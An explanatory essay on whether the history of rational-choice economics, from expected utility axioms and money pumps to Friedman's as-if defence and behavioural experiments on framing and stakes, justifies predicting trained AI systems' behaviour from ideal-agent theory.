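# Rational-choice economics as a precedent for predicting AI behaviour from ideal theory

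## Ideal agents, real agents and the question for AI

Rational-choice economists explain and predict behaviour by working out what a perfectly rational person, trader or firm would do given certain costs and benefits, then forecasting that real ones will do the same. Real people, traders and firms are not perfectly rational, and economists have argued since the 1940s over how much that matters. Some hold that competition pushes behaviour so close to the ideal that a forecaster can ignore the difference. Others have documented repeatable mistakes that a perfectly rational agent would not make.

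Some arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe make the same kind of forecast, using the mathematics of an ideal agent to predict how the systems that companies will train will behave. Economists have predicted human behaviour in this way for about eighty years. Judging how useful their experience is for AI requires a basic understanding of the ideal agent and of how companies train a model.

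### Expected utility theory

The ideal agent of economics follows expected utility theory. Each option open to her may lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. She attaches a number, a utility, to every outcome according to how much she wants it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of these numbers after multiplying each by the probability of its outcome, and the ideal agent picks the option with the highest sum. For an option L with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

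EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales introduces expected utility with an example about money. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. He then replaces pounds with utilities, because people care about more than money.

A holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities are derived from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff is assigned a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.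 The end points are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4 and she makes the same choices.

This method assumes that she judges lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived that assumption from four conditions on preferences, the axioms of the theory:

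- **Completeness:** of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing, C.

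An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as though she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and the converse also holds. Such preferences are called coherent. The axioms constrain only how preferences fit together, so a coherent agent can want anything, whether to cure malaria or to collect bottle tops.

Each of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. For example, a person might not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If a preference is simply what someone would choose, completeness holds automatically, since she has to choose something. But if it is a judgement about which option is better, she may not have one. Continuity seems wrong to many people when one of the outcomes is death. They deny that any gamble with their life is worth $10, even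 though they would accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

### The money pump

A common argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent who violates them can lose money. For example, an agent might violate transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay 1 to swap any item for one she prefers, and she starts with A and 10 in cash. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She prefers what she is offered each time, so she pays for all three trades and ends up with A again and 7 in cash. The dealer can repeat this cycle, which decision theorists call a money pump.

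People can have sensible reasons for circular preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in both cases she prefers the smaller amount for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

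An obvious reply is that she should anticipate the dealer's offers. Suppose she knows all three in advance and reasons backwards from the last. If she holds B, she will pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A and 7, whereas refusing it means keeping C and 9, which she prefers. So she makes the first trade and declines the second. The pump fails because she has paid 1 and ended with C, which she prefers to A.

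Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. In one of his versions, the dealer begins by demanding 1 to leave her alone with A. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, C for A at no charge. She reasons backwards again. At the last offer she would take C, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the opening demand a choice between A less 1 and B, and she prefers A less 1. This time her foresight leads her to pay, although she could have kept A for nothing by saying no three times.

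Gustafsson finds convincing money pumps against breaches of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one against breaches of continuity. Bales illustrates this with an agent who will pay a penny to escape a 10 per cent risk of a bad outcome, a 0.01 per cent risk, or any smaller risk. This behaviour is odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Even a perfect money pump does not show that people with circular preferences will lose money, because a dealer would first have to find them, know what they want and have the goods to trade.

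### How agents should choose and how they do

Expected utility theory has served both as a normative theory, of how an ideal agent would choose, and as a descriptive theory, of how actual agents choose. Money-pump arguments support it as a normative theory, but only observation can show whether it describes actual agents well. The French economist Maurice Allais raised an early challenge to it as a descriptive theory.

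In his puzzle, with prizes adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing in each case. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble on $2,500 in the second.

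No utility function fits both answers. If the utility of nothing is 0, taking the certain sum means that u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400), which reduces to 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500). Taking the gamble in the second choice means the reverse, that 0.34·u(2,400) < 0.33·u(2,500). The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option you take. By the independence axiom, they should not affect which option you prefer.

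The pattern is common. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found it in 17 of 29 subjects in a 1974 study, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites along with other early experiments. Even Leonard Savage, the statistician who developed the best-known version of expected utility theory for cases where the probabilities aren't given, chose this way. When Allais put such choices to him in Paris in 1952, Savage gave answers that violated his own axioms. On reflection, he decided that he had made a mistake, similar to holding two contradictory beliefs, and he kept the axioms. Allais thought the axioms should be given up because otherwise sensible people chose this way.

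They disagreed about the normative theory. Allais had clearly found a failure in expected utility as a description of behaviour. The theory still has wide support as an account of how people ought to choose, but few specialists now think it accurately describes how they do choose. Some of its axioms hold up better than others. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon presented experienced business executives with arguments for and against the principles they had broken. They tended to correct their violations of transitivity, but were much less likely to change choices like those in Allais's puzzle. A forecaster who assumes only transitive preferences is less likely to be wrong than one who assumes the whole theory.

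In the strong version of the descriptive theory, people actually have degrees of belief and desire, which determine their choices according to the formula. In the weaker version, an observer can predict people's choices as if this were true, whatever goes on in their heads. For example, a shopkeeper who copies a successful neighbour's prices may charge exactly what a profit-maximiser would, without calculating anything. Milton Friedman's defence of economic theory needs only this as-if rationality, which he expected competition to produce.

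The modest, as-if form of the claim is attractive for thinking about machines because it does not require them to calculate the ideal choice. Exact calculation is infeasible in any complicated setting, since the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture. But the as-if claim still needs a reason why a process that does not calculate expected utility would choose as though it did. Money pumps provide one only if something in the agent's surroundings actually penalises incoherence.

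### How a language model is made

The most widely used AI systems are built around language models, and nobody writes down a utility function for a language model. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in passages from an enormous body of text, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers then refine the model by reinforcement learning, in which they score its outputs and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one form, the scores reflect human preferences between outputs. In another, used for tasks such as mathematics and programming where correctness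 can be checked, the scores reward correct answers.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning shape a model differently. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction of text, much of it written by people with all the inconsistencies that Allais found. Reinforcement learning is closer to the economist's picture because it trains the model to increase a score. But developers apply that score from outside, and its use in training does not imply that the finished model wants a high score or has coherent preferences over anything else. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

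### Economics as the test case

Without such a theory, some writers on catastrophic risk have reasoned from the ideal agent, arguing for example that a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximised expected utility because otherwise others could exploit it. This is a descriptive claim that rests on a normative theory, and economics has tried this kind of prediction longer than any other discipline. Economists who have defended it have usually pointed to features of the agent's environment. Firms that choose badly may go bankrupt. Traders who spot a wrong price can profit by buying low and selling high, which is called arbitrage and tends to correct the price. People who face the same decision often, and quickly learn how it turned out, may stop making the same mistake.

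Economists still disagree about how well these pressures work on people and firms. For AI, it is also unclear whether training, or the markets where companies sell AI products, creates similar pressures. If so, researchers trying to make AI systems pursue what people intend, a field called alignment, could use a theory of ideal agents to learn a good deal about systems that nobody has yet built. Otherwise, they need a science of trained networks based on experiments that test what each kind of training produces.

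## The case that competition makes agents act as if rational

The argument that competition makes firms behave rationally grew out of a dispute over how businesses set prices. In the standard theory, a firm maximises profit by expanding output until the income from selling one more unit, its marginal revenue, falls to the cost of producing it, its marginal cost. In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen did not work this way. Kishore (2020), in *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing*, gives their sample as 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. Most based their prices on "full cost", the average cost of a unit, including its share of overheads such as rent, plus an allowance for profit.

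The two methods can lead to different prices. Suppose a baker pays £100 a day in rent and £1 for the ingredients of each loaf. At £3 a loaf she sells 100 a day. Each 50p increase in price loses her 25 sales, and each 50p cut gains her 25. Her full cost is £2 a loaf, she adds £1 for profit, and £3 happens to be her most profitable price. Then her rent rises to £150. She owes it however many loaves she sells, so £3 is still her best price and would leave her a profit of £50. If she keeps adding £1 to her full cost, she will charge £3.50, sell 75 loaves and make £37.50.

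Many firms still say they use full-cost pricing. Altomonte (2015) presents survey answers from more than 14,000 European firms. Of those that set their own prices, roughly 75 per cent said they added a markup to total costs, and 25 per cent to variable or marginal costs. Actual prices in American industries also follow the cost of variable inputs less closely where fixed costs are likely to be more important, as one would expect if firms priced on total cost.

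### Machlup's reply

Lester (1946), in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems*, extended the dispute to the labour market. Standard theory implies that firms employ fewer people when wages rise, but some of the evidence in the dispute suggested that their demand for labour hardly responded to wages.

The economist Fritz Machlup replied the same year that the theory does not require businessmen to do the calculations. He compared them to a driver overtaking a lorry. In a theory of overtaking, the driver estimates the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, and calculates whether he can accelerate in time, but a real driver judges the situation and overtakes without calculating.

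In *Theories of the Firm*, a lecture looking back on the quarrel, Machlup (1967) explained what he thought such a theory could predict. A theory of driving can predict that traffic will slow in fog, but not that Mr X will slow down, or how fast the traffic was moving beforehand. In the same way, an economist can predict that higher wages will raise the price of cotton textiles without knowing what any one manufacturer will charge. The theory gives the direction of the change but little guide to its size. Machlup was untroubled by managers who care about things other than profit. He argued that if a tariff shuts out their foreign competitors, they may take some of the gain as golf and cocktail parties, but output will still rise, though by a little less.

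Machlup limited this defence to industries with many firms. Where there are only a few sellers, an economist has to study how each of them behaves, just as traffic on an almost empty road depends on who is driving. Hall and Hitch's conclusion was about markets with few sellers, so Machlup's argument does not apply to much of their evidence.

Machlup also admitted that he had slipped in 1946 by writing of costs and revenues as businessmen "perceived or fancied" them, which gave the impression that the theory described real people's thinking after all. Armen Alchian, who was teaching the dispute to his students in California, thought both sides had missed the point. As Alchian later told it, Lester said the theory was wrong because businessmen don't think in marginal terms, and Machlup said it was right because they do.

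### Alchian's survivors

Alchian also worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force, where he tested the formulas that contractors used to forecast the cost of building aircraft. He found that forecasts for a run of 1,000 planes were wrong by an average of 25 per cent, according to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008), a history of Alchian's ideas.

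Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, starts from the premise that any action a firm takes could turn out in several ways. One investment might have a higher average return and another a smaller risk of a heavy loss, so the firm cannot choose between them just by aiming to maximise profit. A utility function could rank them, but Alchian thought economists had yet to settle on one.

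He then removes foresight to see how much an economist could still predict. He imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that before long everyone still moving will be on it. If the petrol stations later move to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can start again and those on the old road run out, so the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course.

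Firms can change in the same way. Suppose every businessman says in a survey that he keeps his workforce the same when wages rise. Firms that already use more machinery and less labour will see their costs go up by less, so more of them will survive. In time the average firm will employ fewer people for the machinery it has, as the standard theory predicts. Alchian's forecast is about the population of firms, so it can be right even if no individual firm changes, and surveys like Lester's cannot refute it. But firms take time to fail, and in the meantime Lester could be right that employment barely responds.

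Real firms do have some foresight, and Alchian adds it back in modest forms, mainly imitation. Managers who are unsure what will work copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he counts the conventional markup among the habits that spread this way. Some managers copy badly and accidentally find something better, which others then copy. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

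Firms also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best possible policy. For that to happen, a firm would have to be able to tell whether each trial had worked, and every step towards the best policy would have to be an improvement. A short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the heap. When conditions keep changing, a firm cannot tell whether a trial has worked, because it never learns how its old policy would have done in the new conditions.

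A firm can survive without maximising anything. It needs to make a profit, and for that it only has to do better than its actual competitors, however poorly they perform. The baker who charged £3.50 gave up £12.50 a day and stayed in business. She is in danger only if a rival sets a better price and takes enough of her customers.

Long survival doesn't prove that a firm is well run either, since even a firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

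Alchian concluded that selection works only on what firms have tried, and that an economist who expects them to converge on the ideal policy may be "pushing his luck too far". Levallois reads him as predicting an industry made up of maximising firms, but Alchian did not go that far. Critics, including the economist Edith Penrose, asked what keeps a firm's habits stable long enough to be selected, as genes keep an animal's traits stable.

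### Friedman's leaves, billiard player and firms

Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's article, made a bolder claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, however unrealistic its assumptions. He dismissed the surveys of businessmen because he thought asking them how they made decisions was about as useful as asking octogenarians to account for their long lives.

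The essay, reprinted in the philosopher Daniel Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007), compares firms to leaves and to an expert billiard player. Leaves are arranged around a tree as if each had worked out where it would get the most sunlight. They are generally denser on the south side, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves cannot calculate, but they grow better in the sun. The billiard player takes his shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls. He probably doesn't, but he would not be an expert unless he could get much the same results. Similarly, firms behave as if they knew all their costs and revenues and maximised their expected returns. Their decisions may come from habit or pure chance, but a firm prospers and can expand when its decisions match what a maximiser would do, and tends to lose resources when they don't.

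That last step overlooks Alchian's point that a firm can fall short of the maximum and still make money. Friedman put more weight on the theory's record. He wrote that economists had applied it to countless problems and that evidence had repeatedly failed to contradict its implications. He conceded that this evidence was scattered through memoranda and articles and extremely hard to document, which leaves a sceptic with little to check.

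His examples also involve different processes, as the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2012) points out in *A tale of two classics*. Trees arrange their leaves well because of genetic evolution, and billiard players learn through practice. Competition eliminates badly run firms, a process Wilson counts as cultural evolution.

These processes work at different speeds and need different conditions. Evolution takes many generations and depends on inherited differences. A billiard player can improve in an afternoon if she sees where the balls go. Elimination changes the mix of firms only as fast as some fail and others grow, and it need not improve any single firm. Evidence that one process works is therefore weak evidence for the others. Expert billiards players show what practice with immediate feedback can do, but a company that builds a factory every ten years gets no such practice.

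A forecaster can also misjudge what a process selects for. In Wilson's example, a biologist who assumes that a foraging animal maximises its energy intake will predict its behaviour badly if the animal is balancing food against the risk of being eaten.

The as-if claim is most defensible when it combines Alchian's conditions with Machlup's modest idea of a prediction. Suppose an industry has many different firms, none of which can last long without a profit. Some already use methods close to the best available, and good methods persist or spread by imitation. If a tax or a wage changes and stays at its new level for long enough, prices and output will move in the same direction as if every firm maximised its profit, whatever managers believe. Economists have since tested the survival part of this claim with formal models. Gary Becker argued that limited budgets alone would produce some of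 the predicted responses, even in consumers who choose at random.

### Looking under the hood

In "Why Look Under the Hood?", an essay in the same anthology, Hausman grants for the sake of argument that economists only want accurate predictions about a limited class of things, such as market prices. He argues that they still should not ignore a theory's assumptions, and compares them to someone buying a used car. The buyer only wants a car that drives safely, economically and comfortably, but she should check the engine as well as take a test drive, because the drive covers only a small sample of what the car will do. If she could test everything it would ever do, she would learn nothing more from the engine. A mechanic's opinion is especially useful when the car breaks down or she wants to use it in new conditions.

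A theory's past successes are a sample too, and people most need a theory where they do not already know the answer. Forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built are an extreme case. Hausman allows that a long record of success makes it less important to inspect a theory's assumptions, just as a friend's old Mustang needs less inspection after seven years without trouble. Some faults also don't matter, such as broken air conditioning in a car driven in Alaska. The economist Herbert Simon, in a reply that Hausman reprints, proposed a rule for telling which false assumptions are harmless. If real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately correct. To use this rule, a forecaster has to find out how close the conditions are to the assumptions.

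The baker shows how a theory can predict correctly in the cases used to test it and then fail in a new one. When the price of flour goes up, she raises her prices, as a profit-maximiser would. An economist who had watched her through several such rises could treat her as a maximiser and be right about the direction every time. He would then predict that a higher rent would leave her prices unchanged, and he would be wrong. He could have avoided the mistake by asking her how she set her prices.

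An as-if theorist can reply that Friedman regarded a statement of where the theory works as part of the theory. The formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, so it is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, or for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. He also thought that a botanist looking for the limits of the leaf hypothesis should examine the kind of tree and the soil, rather than the leaves' mathematical ability. By the same reasoning, an economist should ask how strong the competition is rather than how the manager thinks. If the baker's street were full of bakers charging £3, she could not sell many loaves at £3.50, whatever her method.

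One of Friedman's examples makes this reply less convincing. Friedman expected that economists could predict how a permanent cigarette tax would affect retail prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, firms that sell identical goods and have no influence over the price. The same assumption would have failed under the price controls of the Second World War. Costs must have risen while the legal maximum price stayed the same, so perfect competitors would have produced less, but the manufacturers produced substantially more. Friedman's explanation was that each wanted to protect its market share and the prestige of its brand, especially since a tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost to the government. He thought economists would doubtless have recognised this in advance. To do so, they would have had to look at what the companies were trying to achieve, which is the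 kind of inspection Hausman recommends.

### When the table changes

Friedman's billiard player is another case in which the forecaster needs to know how the agent works. If the table is fitted with a slower cloth, a player who really calculates her shots can put the new friction into her equations and play as well as before. A player who relies on practice will leave her first few shots short, then improve as she sees where the balls stop. The two could have been equally good on the old cloth, so even a long record of their past shots would not tell them apart. Friedman was confident in the hypothesis because the player would not otherwise be an expert, but that reason applies only to the tables on which she became an expert.

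*Motor learning mechanisms are not modified by feedback manipulations* describes a laboratory version of a changed table. In the experiment, 32 people played pool with a real cue and ball while wearing headsets that showed them a virtual table. After 75 normal shots, the display rotated the cue ball's path by 5 degrees for the next 150, then returned to normal for 25. Over a metre, a 5-degree rotation takes the ball nearly 9 cm off course, more than its own width. A player who fully understood the altered table would allow for this from the first shot, but predicting how many shots a real player will need to adjust requires knowing how people learn.

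Practice can correct her aim only because she sees each miss straight away and can try again. If she found out the results months later, or if the cloth changed after every shot, she would be like Alchian's firms, unable to tell whether an adjustment had helped. A club could still adapt to a new cloth by dropping players who lost and recruiting others at random, keeping those whose habits happened to suit the cloth. Its results would improve even if no player learned anything, but only after many had lost.

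## The case that errors are systematic, and what stakes and practice do to them

A theory that assumes perfectly rational agents can still predict average behaviour when people make many errors, as long as the errors cancel out. If half the shoppers in a market pay slightly too much and the other half slightly too little, a forecaster who treats them all as rational will still be right about the average. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that many errors do not cancel out, because most people err in the same direction. Some economists objected that the participants in these experiments had little money at stake and no chance to practise. Experimenters have since tested both objections, some by offering more than a month's income for correct answers and others by taking money from people who contradicted themselves.

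### One choice described in two ways

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), asked 126 students to imagine being $300 richer. The students chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing, and 72 per cent took the sure gain. Another 128 students imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Of these, 64 per cent took the gamble.

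Both groups faced the same choice. Once the imaginary windfall is added in, the sure option leaves a student $400 richer, and the gamble leaves her either $300 or $500 richer. If w is the money she already has, the majority in the first group chose as if

u(w + 400) > 0.5·u(w + 300) + 0.5·u(w + 500)

and the majority in the second group chose as if the reverse were true. No utility function over total wealth fits both. The sure $400 attracted 72 per cent of one group and 36 per cent of the other, so if the groups were alike, the wording alone would have changed the answers of at least 36 students in every hundred.

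Expertise did little to reduce the effect of wording in a similar study, in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 out of 100 patients live through surgery, and others that 10 out of 100 die. Both groups read that all patients live through radiation therapy, but that fewer are alive after five years than with surgery. Eighteen per cent of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. The difference was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients at a clinic.

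Tversky and Kahneman also showed both versions of such a problem to the same people and discussed the inconsistency with them. Many wanted to be consistent but also to keep both answers. Savage had decided that his own inconsistent answer to Allais was a mistake, but for these people the contradiction was more like an optical illusion, which persists after the viewer has measured the lines.

### Prospect theory

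Kahneman and Tversky had proposed an explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. It differs from expected utility theory in what people value and in how they treat probabilities. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, rather than their total wealth. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which economists call loss aversion.

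A made-up value function shows how this produces the students' answers. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth √x and a loss of x dollars is worth −2√x. The sure gain of $100 is worth 10, and the even chance of $200 is worth 0.5 × 14.1, or about 7, so the student takes the sure gain. The sure loss of $100 is worth −20, and the even chance of losing $200 is worth about −14, so she gambles. The wording matters because it sets the starting point from which she measures gains and losses.

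Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and y with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing, the value is

V = π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y)

where v is the value function and π turns a stated probability into a weight. People give small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little, and they respond strongly to the difference between a certainty and a near-certainty. This accounts for Allais's puzzle. In a simpler version, 78 per cent of students preferred a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45. When Tversky and Kahneman cut both chances to a quarter of their size, 58 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30.

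They then described the second of these choices as a game in two stages. There was a 75 per cent chance that the game would end at once with nothing. If it continued, the player would get either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, whichever she had picked before the game began. Her overall chances were still 25 per cent for $30 and 20 per cent for $45, but now 74 per cent of people picked the $30. A group of 72 physicians showed the same pattern when choosing between two cancer treatments. The share who preferred the treatment with the better chance of immediate survival rose from 32 to 68 per cent when the question first separated out the patients whom neither treatment could help.

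### Why one theory may not do both jobs

After Allais, many theorists dropped the independence axiom to try to keep a single theory of both how people should choose and how they do. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this could not account for their results, because people also violated two principles that hardly anyone would give up. One is invariance, the principle that the way a choice is described should not affect what people choose. The other is dominance, the principle that nobody should take an option that is worse than another in some circumstances and better in none.

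To test dominance, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In one, people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, they chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73 per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 whatever happens. Only 3 per cent chose that combination. When Tversky and Kahneman did the addition for people, everyone chose the better combination.

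They concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate". A normative theory has to include invariance and dominance, which will make it wrongly predict what people do. The argument works if an accurate theory has to cover every kind of choice, but Friedman would have been satisfied with a theory that predicted prices and output, even if it failed on questionnaires about marbles and diseases.

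The experiments are also somewhat encouraging for the rational-choice economist, since nearly everyone obeyed dominance when they could see that it applied. But this means that a forecaster who knows what people want and what their options are also needs to know how those options look to them, which a utility function doesn't describe.

### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose each person's estimate of some quantity equals the true value plus a shared error, b, and an individual random error. In a large enough crowd, the random errors cancel and the average estimate is the true value plus b. Adding more people makes the average more stable but does not reduce b.

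A standard question about breast cancer shows how this can happen. One per cent of women screened at age 40 have the disease. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 will have cancer and a positive result, and about 95 will have a positive result without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8 per cent chance of having the disease. People typically give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is, an error called base-rate neglect. Averaging a thousand such answers would still produce an overestimate.

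Shared reactions can matter for whole economies too. In a telephone survey by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people judged a company that was making a small profit in a town with high unemployment. When the company cut wages by 7 per cent and there was no inflation, 62 per cent called it unfair. When it raised wages by only 5 per cent and inflation was 12 per cent, 22 per cent called it unfair. Workers lose a similar amount of purchasing power either way, so an economist who assumed that only purchasing power mattered would expect both policies to meet the same resistance.

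In some markets, even a shared error need not affect prices, because better-informed traders can profit by offsetting it. To predict individual behaviour, a forecaster needs to know whether people stop making the error when they have a reason and an opportunity to correct it.

### Preference reversals

Economists tested this most thoroughly on an inconsistency that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported in 1968. Suppose someone is offered either an 80 per cent chance of £10 or a 20 per cent chance of £40, and she chooses the safer bet. But when asked what each bet is worth to her, she says £7 for the safer one and £11 for the riskier one. Her prices imply that she prefers the bet she turned down.

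If she is willing to trade on these answers, a dealer can exploit her. He sells her the long shot for £10.50, which is less than she says it is worth, and lets her exchange it for the safer bet, which she prefers. He then buys the safer bet from her for £7.50, which is more than she says it is worth, leaving her with no bet and £3 poorer.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while few make the opposite mistake. Random carelessness would not easily explain this imbalance. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced it mainly to people overpricing the long shot. A price is an amount of money, so people asked for one concentrate on the amount they could win. They give the prize less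 weight when they choose between the bets.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods were to blame. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they varied the procedure and paid people according to their decisions, but the reversals persisted. Collins and James (2015) explain that experimenters usually compare a participant's direct choice between bets with the prices she sets on them. She names the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Overstating her price can only hurt her, because she may miss an offer she would have been glad to take. The method gives her a reason to answer honestly, but it doesn't help her work out what the bet is worth.

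### Raising the stakes

The payments in such experiments are usually small, and an economist may suspect that people would think harder about a mortgage. Tversky and Kahneman expected higher stakes to help only with some errors. Money makes people pay attention and take longer, so it should reduce careless mistakes. But if someone sees the shorter of two lines as the longer, offering her more money will not change how the lines look to her, and she will need a ruler to tell which is longer.

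In a 1999 survey of experiments, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth concluded that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". But the studies of reasoning errors had mostly compared small payments with none. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger payments on 1,236 college students in Nairobi. A student could earn a bonus of $1.30 at standard stakes and $130 at high stakes. The high bonus was more than a typical month's income for these students and, adjusted for the cost of living, equivalent to about $2,350 in the United States.

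They chose four well-known errors in problems that have a correct answer. The first was base-rate neglect, tested with questions like the breast cancer one. The second was anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. The third was tested with a logic puzzle that asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". People often turn over the card showing Q, which cannot break the rule, and leave the one showing "not Q", which can. The fourth was tested with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Two of the problems came in an abstract and a more intuitive form, making six tasks. Each student first did one type of problem without a bonus, then a different type at either standard or high stakes, assigned at random.

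The students took the high stakes seriously and spent about 40 per cent longer on their answers. But they improved measurably, and only modestly, on just one of the six tasks, the questions with a tempting wrong answer. On the other five, the difference in error rates between standard and high stakes was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with a month's income at stake, the students got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. These errors are still easy to reproduce decades after psychologists first reported them.

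The result surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, a mix of professional experimental economists and Harvard students who had studied the field, to predict it. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25 per cent from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25 per cent from the standard bonus to the high one.

Stakes have more effect in some other kinds of experiment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse small shares, but when the sum is large they behave more like the selfish, rational players of economic theory. Raising the stakes can change their minds because they already know how much money they lose by refusing. Higher stakes may make a student try harder, but if she doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result, the extra effort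 won't teach her.

An economist could object that the students had to answer alone, whereas someone outside a laboratory with a month's income at stake might ask a statistician. That is a fair objection to applying the result to large firms, which can hire experts. But if the objection is right, people decide well because they can get help, not because the prize is large.

Studies of real markets and professional sport also find errors at high stakes. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer (2011) found that professional golfers hole putts less reliably when they are trying to beat par than when they are trying to avoid doing worse than par. Every stroke counts the same towards the final score, so par should make no difference. Loss aversion would explain why it does. Such studies show that errors can persist when rewards are large but, as Enke and colleagues note, they do not carefully compare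 large rewards with ordinary ones.

### Taking money from people who contradict themselves

Practice might correct errors that higher stakes do not, especially if each mistake immediately costs money. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put people whose prices and choices disagreed through a losing cycle of trades like the dealer's. These people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They did the same with new pairs of bets, so they had learned more than the right answers to particular questions.

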